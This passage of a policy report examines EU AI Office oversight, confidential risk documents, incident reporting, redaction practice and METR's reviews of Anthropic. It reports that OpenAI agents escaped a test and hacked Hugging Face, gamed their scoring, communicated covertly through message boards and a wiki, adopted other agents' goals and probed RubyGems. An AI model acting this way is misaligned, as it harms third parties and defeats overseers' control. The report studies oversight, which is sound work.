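The transparency index also suggests that developers' own choices cause most of the gaps. It scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Risk tests reported without methods, unnamed evaluators and missing information about safeguards were already common. In every large group of indicators about data, computing power and other resources, at least one company disclosed almost everything and another disclosed nothing. Wan and colleagues conclude that each company's own priorities explain most of this variation.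 Copyright lawsuits and competition give all developers some reason for secrecy, but they cannot explain why companies facing similar pressures disclose such different amounts.

The index shows no sign that official confidentiality has made developers more secretive. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But this comparison came too early to show what the Code had changed, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Confidentiality could still make developers more secretive in principle, since a company that has satisfied a regulator may see less need to satisfy the public.

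Some information is missing because nobody has produced it. If a developer never ran a human uplift trial, opening the AI Office's files would not reveal how much its model helps a novice. To find out, an authority would have to ask for a trial or run one itself.

Official confidentiality matters most for information that only an authority has. The AI Office can compare the unredacted Model Reports of several developers and notice if one uses a much weaker test. Cal OES can see whether two companies have reported the same kind of incident. American officials know the results of their classified cyber tests. A developer could publish its own part of this material, unless a contract or classification rule prevents it, but it could not publish the comparison with other developers or tell the public how carefully the AI Office had read its Model Report.

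## Who checks the authority when its files are closed?

Several bodies can check parts of the AI Office's work, but none both routinely reads its files and can tell the public what they contain. This weakens the argument that the public doesn't need to read risk documents because an expert authority reads everything. The argument assumes that the Office receives the important information, that it has enough skilled people to examine it, and that someone would notice if it did its job badly.

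### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, the AI Office supervised frontier developers mainly through private conversations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

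The AI Office first requested information from model providers on 24 August, in a letter titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its release. Separately, it had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with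 copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name any recipients.

Other press accounts differ, mostly because they combine the safety questions with the copyright questions. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) connected the requests to the summer's incidents. According to Virkkunen, the larger group was answering questions about copyright, though a reader of these reports could conclude that the Office had questioned dozens of companies about rogue models.

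The accounts also differ on names and dates. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. It dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August, which is too late because Euractiv had already published her interview. The names were less certain at the time. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission acknowledged recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether they were among the 30.

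In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, the same subjects she had listed in August, so she may have been talking about the August letters.

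The Commission's notice of the scientific panel's November meeting describes different questions, about every instance in which a model had breached containment. Most likely, the Office sent a broad set of requests in August and more specific ones to OpenAI and Anthropic later. A list of dates and recipients would be enough to confirm this. "Investigation" is a fair term in everyday language, but Euronews reported no finding that either company had broken the law.

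The Commission has published none of the answers, and it does not appear to have said which companies replied or whether the answers satisfied it. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request may receive another and then risks a fine. Publishing a refusal would at least show that the Office had met resistance.

### What did OpenAI disclose about Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face hack is the best-documented incident that a developer reported to the AI Office. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had caused it during an internal test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

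In a longer report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that, with safeguards reduced for the test, its models had gamed their scoring, pursued tasks too persistently, communicated without permission and adopted goals passed on by other agents. Huxiu criticises the report for leaving out an important part of the history. Outside experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed models using message boards to communicate during tests in May and June but had let training continue.

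OpenAI also reported the hack to the AI Office, but that report is not public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI filed its report after the public announcement.

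### Did OpenAI have to report the hack?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack, both because of the kind of harm it caused and because it began in a test. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but only to serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious under the Act:

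- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The hack fits most easily under the last heading, if damage to computer systems counts as harm to property and the damage was serious enough. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, so signatories such as OpenAI have another reason to report.

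The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained, according to MLex (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

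An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face hack had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Arnold and Llerena thought reporting was not mandatory, so they used the incident to argue for better rules on sharing information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

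The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, since a laboratory's freedom to experiment is not a good reason to ignore damage to someone else's computers. But the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, its part in the hack gives the Commission a connection to those duties that it would lack if a purely internal model escaped.

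A court may eventually settle the question. Until then, developers should not have to learn the Commission's interpretation from an anonymous official. The Commission could publish written guidance on escaped models without revealing any company's secrets.

### The incidents OpenAI did not report

The AI Office cannot read a report that a developer never files. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

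A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face hack, apparently the worst of its known incidents.

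Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that it did and that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both refer to the same official warning, that incident reporting is not just a matter of ticking a box, so Hennis may have mistaken a remark about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because it is later and the outlet had questioned the Commission directly.

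Hennis also points out that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can check whether the company reported without undue delay.

The public has learned very little about how the Commission assessed these incidents. The Office wanted more than the companies had volunteered, and the Commission was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other developers. The public does not know whether the Office considered the report complete or the changes adequate. Most of the public facts came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators. In the RubyGems case, the Office may itself have depended on the researchers who made the incident public.

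### Who can see the files, and whom can they tell?

The bodies and tools that might reveal a mistake by the AI Office have very different access to information.

| Check | What it can see | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commission briefings, documents requested at its suggestion, and models its experts help to evaluate | The Commission; confidentiality rules limit what it can tell others |
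| European Parliament | The Commission's answers to questions, and public documents | Anyone |
| EU courts | Evidence in cases that someone brings | The public, through judgments that may omit secrets |
| European Ombudsman | Commission documents relevant to an inquiry | The public, without the confidential content |
| Readers of published decisions and fines | What the Commission publishes | Anyone |
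| Users of the complaint tool | Their own evidence | The AI Office, and others if no duty of secrecy applies |
| Users of the whistleblower tool | Information from their work | The AI Office in confidence; the public in limited circumstances |

The scientific panel has the most relevant expertise. It has 60 independent AI experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel issues a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model and appoint panel members to help, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*.

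These powers are useful when officials have missed a danger, but less so when the officials are the problem, because the panel needs the Commission to request the documents and then advises it on them. Members can still give unwelcome advice. According to Euronews, they warned Virkkunen at a meeting in October that leading developers had inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

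Members of the European Parliament can speak more freely, but they see less. Virkkunen disclosed how many people work on AI safety at the Office in answer to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member. Another member could ask how often the Office has demanded test transcripts, since the answer would not expose any developer's methods. But a member would have to know about a particular weakness in a Model Report before asking about it.

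The courts are more likely to correct the Office for being too strict than for being too lenient. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a fined company has a strong incentive to challenge it. A researcher who thinks the Office should have acted usually can't sue, because EU law generally requires her to show that a decision concerns her directly and individually. She can challenge the refusal of an access request, but the court would then review the Commission's decision to withhold documents rather than its supervision. A private compliance dialogue may not produce any decision that a court could review.

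The Ombudsman can help with part of this problem, but the Commission can reject her recommendations, as it did in the X case. She is also better able to find an unjustified delay than an error in a biological weapons test.

Published decisions could show how the Office interprets the law. As adopted in 2024, Article 101 provides for the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate" but does not expressly require it to publish them. The Commission would probably announce a large fine anyway, to deter other companies. It has less reason to publicise a case that it closed without action, although someone would need to see such decisions to judge whether the Office was too lenient.

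The two reporting tools are mainly for checking on companies, not on the Office. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but only to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises. A customer could complain about a chatbot, for example, but has no direct way to complain that the developer's Model Report is misleading. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

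The whistleblower tool covers model providers. An engineer might use it to tell the Office about test results the Office didn't know to request. No other check in the table can do this as easily. If the Office ignores the warning, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects some people who then go public. That protection is less certain for an employee in San Francisco than for one in Paris.

### Who benefits from the draft rules on file access?

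The Commission's draft rules of October 2026 on access to the file would mainly benefit the company under investigation, whose outside advisers could use the evidence to defend it. Even people who complained about the company would get no general right to read any of the file.

Rijo explains that the draft applies to AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and to those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would fall into the first group. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

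Model providers already have comparable rights under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, so the same company could rely on it in a case about its model and on the new regulation in a case about its chatbot.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the safeguards but wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This request is sensible because an outside researcher who reports a dangerous model may depend on the same company for access to its next one, and could be reluctant to help if the company's lawyers might learn her name.

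The draft could also prolong secrecy. Its rules on fines would give the Commission five years to act, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. These rules would limit how long companies are legally exposed, but the public might have to wait much longer for documents that the Commission withholds while proceedings are open.

File access matters for oversight because it gives the accused company enough information to argue that the Office has been unfair. However, critics who think the Office has been too lenient cannot read the same evidence. A published decision would partly correct this imbalance if it explained what the Office considered and why it accepted or rejected the company's case.

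### Can the Office read what it receives?

The AI Office has stronger technical staff than it did a year ago, but not enough people to read everything. Before its enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told Müller that it had more than 140 employees. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports, citing Pisonero Hernández, that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible for the new powers at 36 people. The figures of 40 and 36 may reflect different dates or ways of counting, but they suggest a similar capacity.

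The Office had trouble filling its senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described vacancies for the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser, although the Office had recruited respected researchers and a specialist from Britain's AI Security Institute. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported that the safety post stayed empty from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Delescluse was appointed in December 2025. By the end of July 2026, the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

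Reading all 500 transcripts in the earlier cyberattack example, at ten minutes each, would take one person about two weeks. A full check of a Model Report based on 30 tests of that size would take the same person roughly a year and a half, and new models would come out long before she finished.

Officials can read a sample of the transcripts and use AI to search the rest for signs of deception or unexpected success. This makes staff size less important, but someone still has to check what the search missed. If the Office used a model made by a company it supervises, it would also have to consider whether that model could reliably assess its own developer's evidence.

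### Is the Office too close to the companies?

Critics of private supervision worry about capture, in which a regulator begins to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Officials who meet the same company experts for months may come to share their assumptions, and some may hope to work for those companies later. Transformer reported that the Office has also recruited from industry, including a staff member from Google. Such hiring is a reason for clear rules on conflicts of interest, but it is not evidence of capture, because an authority with no industry experience might be easier to mislead.

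The Commission's other goals add to the concern. Abate's job covers AI innovation and adoption as well as testing. In May, the main political groups in Parliament called for investment in European alternatives to the leading American models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. A supervisor under pressure to help European AI companies could be tempted to go easy on them. The Commission also has reason to stay on good terms with American companies, since Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

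Supporters of confidentiality reply that private access lets the Office demand more. Some propose placing EU teams inside companies, which would give the Office even closer access but increase the risk of regulatory capture. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack despite doubts about whether it had to, which is consistent with the idea that trust helps. But the hack was already public, and OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, so this is weak evidence that private dialogue leads companies to disclose secrets.

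Two actions are better evidence that the Office is not captured. The Office asked for more when it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission also claimed authority over escaped models, when a regulator that wanted to protect OpenAI would probably have used the testing exemption as an easy excuse to do nothing.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent its August safety questions to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Those companies may have given full answers in private, making another letter unnecessary. But officials may also have treated them more leniently because they knew them better. To help outsiders tell the difference, the Office could publish how many providers answered its safety questions informally, what subjects the questions covered, and how often it asked for the underlying evidence.

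## Can summaries and redacted reports replace full publication?

Summaries and redacted reports can serve most readers as well as full publication if they keep the numbers and reasons behind the developer's conclusion, and if someone else checks what the developer removes. The EU's medicines regulator has published more than a million pages of company reports this way. Most documents that AI developers and online platforms publish fail at least one of these conditions.

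### Six ways to publish part of a document

| Form | Who decides what to leave out | Who can challenge the choice | What readers still cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The developer | An authority that holds the full text | Whether the developer left out a bad result |
| Redacted full text | Usually the developer | An authority, or a court after an access request | The removed passages |
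| Redactions with stated reasons | The developer, which explains each removal | The same bodies, and readers who find a reason implausible | Whether the reasons are true |
| Delayed release | Whoever sets the date, ideally lawmakers or an authority | Applicants who ask for the document earlier | Everything, until the date |
| Anonymised totals | The authority | Legislators, but hardly anyone else | Which developer had the problem, and why |
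| Standard form | The authority writes the questions and the developer answers them | The authority, and readers who compare answers | Whether the answers are true |

A redacted text is better than a summary, even when the developer controls both, because it keeps the original wording and shows where something is missing. However, under the EU Code's Measure 10.2 and California's law, developers need to publish only a summary of a released model's risk assessment.

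Delayed publication works best for information that stops being dangerous, but a fixed delay suits AI poorly. If a developer replaces a model after eight months and publishes the report on it after twelve, the report comes too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on the model. Tying release to an event, such as the repair of a weakness, avoids this problem, but someone has to check that the developer doesn't record the event as happening later than it did.

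Anonymised totals protect developers but give readers little information. If a state agency announced that it received twelve incident reports in 2027, readers could not tell whether six developers had two incidents each or one developer had all twelve. If the total fell to six the next year, the models might have become safer, or the companies might have started to interpret the definition of an incident more narrowly. A breakdown by cause would help, as long as it did not identify the developers.

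### How well do AI developers fill in a standard form?

The training content summary required by the AI Act is the best available test of a standard disclosure form for AI. All providers answer the same questions from the AI Office, and anyone can read the answers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries.

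They turned the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name or a contact address. An evaluator awarded one point, half a point or nothing for each check, with important checks counting for more, and a second person verified the evaluator's work. The checks produce two overall scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it, for example to enforce their copyright.

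In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply to new models, the researchers found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from other developers. They also graded a similar document from Microsoft, which had not labelled it as the required summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
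| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft answered one question about its data with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the part on user data.

Five documents are too few to represent the industry, and the researchers chose the weights themselves without testing them on the summaries' intended users. The scores also rate only the quality of the document, because nobody outside the company can check the answers against the training data. A provider that says it used no data from its users has few further questions to answer and loses no marks for leaving them blank. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, and the form has relatively few questions about that kind of data. This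 grading is sensible if the provider is honest, but a provider that falsely answered "no" would get the same marks.

The AI Office can verify that a provider has filled in the training-data disclosure template correctly but will not check whether the provider used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. It can also act on complaints or on alerts from the scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

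The large developers started publishing summaries once the Office could fine them. Five days after enforcement began on 2 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80 and graded 64 of them (*GPAI Training Transparency*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share a summary, received a C and a D+. The best grades went to small, mostly open projects such as Pleias and Apertus.

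The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face hack, and IBM's Granite 4.2, although IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary. A provider may not need a separate summary for a model built from another one, and the group may have missed summaries published in unexpected places. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act.

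Many of the published answers are vague. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it had crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they had used well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so readers could not work out which pages the models were trained on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so a rights holder cannot tell whether the company used it.

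The deadline therefore produced documents, and the common form made them easy to compare. But the answers were too general for much practical use, partly because the form used open text boxes. The ODI, a British non-profit that works on data practices, criticised the Code's Model Documentation Form for the same weakness and proposed more specific, machine-readable fields. In a risk report, separate boxes for the number of attempts, the number of successes and the scoring rule would be much harder to fill with generalities than a box headed "Describe your evaluation".

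### What did researchers find in the platforms' redacted reports?

Weak content was a bigger problem than heavy redaction in the platforms' first risk reports. In *DSA risk assessment reports*, Albert (2024) counted 19 very large platforms and search engines that published reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. Only TikTok and X had visibly blacked out blocks of text. He wrote that the other companies had either chosen to be open or produced reports with hardly anything worth removing.

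The reports with no marked redactions may also have had text removed. Albert could not establish whether they were identical to the versions the Commission had received, and asked it to say whether they contained hidden redactions. Readers can at least ask about a redaction they can see, although the Commission did not contest X's redactions.

Most of the reports covered the year to August 2023, so they were already more than a year old. They were also hard to compare because the Commission had not prescribed a method for assessing risks. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that each social media platform in its sample followed a different approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta. Instagram's report was almost word for word the same as Facebook's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. Meta's auditor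 declined to assess most of the company's duties on systemic risk because the Commission was investigating them, so readers lost an independent check on areas where officials suspected a problem.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the reports gave few specifics about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. A platform could say it had reduced a risk without giving figures from before and after the change, and publishing its report without redactions would not have supplied them.

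There is little sign so far that publication, and the criticism that followed, led to better reports in the next round. EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, compared the reports of November 2025 with the first set and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described threats to elections and public debate. Platforms still mostly blamed outsiders who misused their services and said little about the services' own design. The comparison covers only one area of risk and two rounds of reports, but it suggests that publicity alone does not improve a report if the authority sets no minimum content. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wants the Commission to specify the data that platforms must disclose, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*.

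Authorities can also write summaries that readers cannot check. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its own overview of the platforms' risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) found that the overview did not clearly link its claims to its sources.

Companies can also alter documents after publishing them. Platforms host the reports on their own websites, and Open Terms Archive (2025) reported that there was no official way to verify whether a company had changed one. It began storing every version itself. The AI Office could do the same for summarised versions of Model Reports at very little cost.

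### How does the European Medicines Agency publish company reports?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a much stricter procedure. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU sends the agency reports on its clinical trials, which often run to thousands of pages. Under a policy in force since 2015, the EMA publishes these reports, whether or not the medicine wins approval. The procedure works as follows:

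1. Around the time the agency's experts finish their assessment, the company submits a second copy of the reports. It marks every passage it wants to remove and justifies each removal made on commercial grounds. It also explains how it has protected patients' identities.
2. Agency staff examine each commercial redaction. They reject it if the information is already public or if the company has not explained how its release would cause harm. The policy's starting point is that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential.
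3. The company can reply and offer further reasons. The agency then decides, and a company that still disagrees can go to court.
4. The agency aims to publish the final version within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on the medicine. Anyone who registers can read it on screen, and people who want to download it for non-commercial research must identify themselves.

The EMA's report on the first year, published in 2018, covered 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages. The agency accepted only 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and about 0.01% of the pages ended up with such a redaction. Companies had asked for about four times as many commercial redactions as they could justify to an expert who had read the whole document, which is a strong argument against letting them decide alone.

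The courts have supported the agency's general approach. In January 2020, the Court of Justice rejected an appeal by PTC Therapeutics, which wanted to stop the EMA from releasing a study report in response to an access request. The Court held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report was confidential. The European Commission could treat Model Reports the same way.

But the work is expensive. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines, but did not resume publication for new active substances until September 2023.

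### What did the full Tamiflu reports change?

Tamiflu, a flu medicine made by Roche, shows what a published article can leave out of a full report. In 2003, an analysis funded by Roche combined ten trials and found that the medicine cut hospital admissions among people with flu from 1.7% to 0.7%. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the analysis when it concluded that Tamiflu prevented complications. Governments bought large stocks for use in a pandemic, with Britain alone spending £424 million.

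In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that researchers had published only two of the ten trials in full. Cochrane's reviewers could not verify the other eight, so they left them out and withdrew their conclusion about complications. They then spent more than four years obtaining the full study reports from the EMA and Roche.

Their new review appeared in April 2014 and used 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 adults and vomiting in about one in 22.

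The full reports did not end the argument. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues analysed data on individual patients, in a study funded by a grant from Roche, and found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed flu who took the medicine. The two teams disagreed partly about which patients to count, since doctors often prescribe the medicine before they know whether a patient has flu. When other researchers had only the published articles, they did not know there was anything to disagree about. The full reports let them see the disagreement and take a side based on the evidence.

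### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A medicine cannot go on sale without approval, so its maker has to give the EMA its reports even if the agency will publish them. An AI developer needs no approval to release a model, and could leave the Code if it had to publish its Model Report. Lawmakers would have to make the report compulsory for a regulator to publish it and still be sure of receiving it, as the EMA can.

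Trial reports also follow an international standard and compare the medicine with a placebo or another treatment, whereas AI developers choose their own tests and often have no comparison group. Readers may therefore learn less from a complete AI report than from a complete trial report. An AI report may also contain instructions that help an attacker, which a trial report rarely does, so an AI authority would have to accept redactions on more than 0.01% of pages. Drug companies can rely on patents after publication, while AI developers protect many of their training methods only by keeping them secret.

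AI also leaves less time for corrections than medicine does. Doctors were still prescribing Tamiflu in 2014, 15 years after its first approval, so even a late correction was useful. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year. An AI authority would therefore have to start checking redactions before release, as the EMA does before approval, and would probably need AI tools to review the pages in time.

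These differences affect how much an authority should publish and how quickly, but they don't weaken the EMA's basic rule that a company proposes redactions and the regulator decides on them.

### Would a public list of developers' judgments help?

Better redaction cannot reveal a decision that the developer never recorded as a decision. Martino Lena proposes a remedy in the article that criticised OpenAI's treatment of refusals. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers must make judgments that better science alone cannot settle. The taxonomy could follow the stages in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it.

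The Office could compare developers' answers, identify those that regularly differ from the rest, and ask them why, but it would not tell them what to decide. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to introduce the system, and argues that a first version could draw on already public documents.

One objection is that developers would fill the list with stock phrases. On refusals, a company might write that it "takes a precautionary approach in line with industry best practice", which would complete the form without giving the reader any useful information. The training summaries support this objection, because the AI Office also wrote the form for those and still received answers such as Microsoft's.

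The list would work better if developers had to report the consequences of each decision as well as the principles behind it. For each decision, a developer could be required to name the main alternative it rejected and report how that alternative would have changed the result. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous questions, the developer would have to report both the 70% and the 40% score and could not substitute a phrase about best practice.

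Some judgments, including OpenAI's decision to rely mainly on GPT-6 Astra's alignment, have no such number. The company could still state in advance what evidence would change its mind. Even an entry as vague as "a significant deterioration" would remain on record when the next model came out, and critics could ask whether the deterioration had occurred.

The proposal is worth trying on these terms, because even an empty answer would show that the company had made a choice and declined to explain it, which readers of a system card cannot learn now. But the Office would need to send back empty answers, as the EMA rejects weak redactions. The answers would also have to be public, along with the list, so that the people outside the company whom Martino Lena wants to help could contest the choices. The Office would have to update the list often, since developers will face decisions next year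 that nobody has thought of yet.

### One paragraph, redacted in two ways

Suppose the risk report on the earlier cyberattack test contains this invented paragraph:

> We let the model attack 50 practice networks ten times each, with its refusals switched off. It succeeded in 6% of its 500 attempts and broke into 18 of the networks. We counted an attempt as a success only if the model obtained an administrator's password. The result is below our threshold for postponing a release, which is half of the networks. In 11 networks, the model used an unfixed flaw in Harbourgate, a remote-login program. Our filter stops 97% of such attacks but misses those that a user spreads over several messages. Two of the seven staff who reviewed the result wanted to postpone the release.

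A reader could check much of the following version:

> We let the model attack 50 practice networks ten times each, with its refusals switched off. It succeeded in 6% of its 500 attempts and broke into 18 of the networks. We counted an attempt as a success only if the model obtained an administrator's password. The result is below the level at which we postpone a release, which is half of the networks. In 11 networks, the model used an unfixed flaw in ████ *(name of a program; misuse; until its maker fixes the flaw)*. Our filter stops 97% of such attacks but misses those that ████ *(way around the filter; misuse; until we close the gap)*. ████ *(one sentence on staff opinions; candour; no release planned)*

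The next version removes more and gives no reasons:

> We let the model attack ████ practice networks ████. It succeeded in 6% of its ████ attempts ████. ████ The result is below the level at which we postpone a release ████. ████ Our filter stops 97% of such attacks ████. ████

What remains in the last version is accurate and sounds reassuring. But the company's threshold applies to the share of networks, which is 36%, and a reader would naturally compare it with the 6% instead. The reader also cannot tell that the filter has a known gap.

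A statistician with the fuller version could also estimate the uncertainty in the result. If the 50 networks are a random sample of the kind the developer is worried about, the model's true success rate on such networks could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. The upper end is at the threshold, so the developer has a much smaller safety margin than "below the level" suggests. The statistician could reasonably ask the developer to test more networks or allow 20 attempts at each.

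She would have to trust the developer that the first bar hides the name of a program, but the AI Office could check because it holds the original.

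## Can outsiders inspect full documents without their being published?

Outsiders can read a developer's confidential risk documents and publish their conclusions. METR has done so at Anthropic several times since October 2025, and in 2026 it twice publicly questioned the company's account of how AI was affecting its research. Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's latest findings, so they have to judge the reviewer and the terms of the review.

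### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review dealt with sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A reader with only the redacted version can't check either finding. METR also admitted that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

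In March 2026, METR compared the full and public versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

The next review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, in which AI models help build their successors. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

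Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. The report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An outside review can therefore check a company's secrecy only if the terms of the review cover what the company withheld.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

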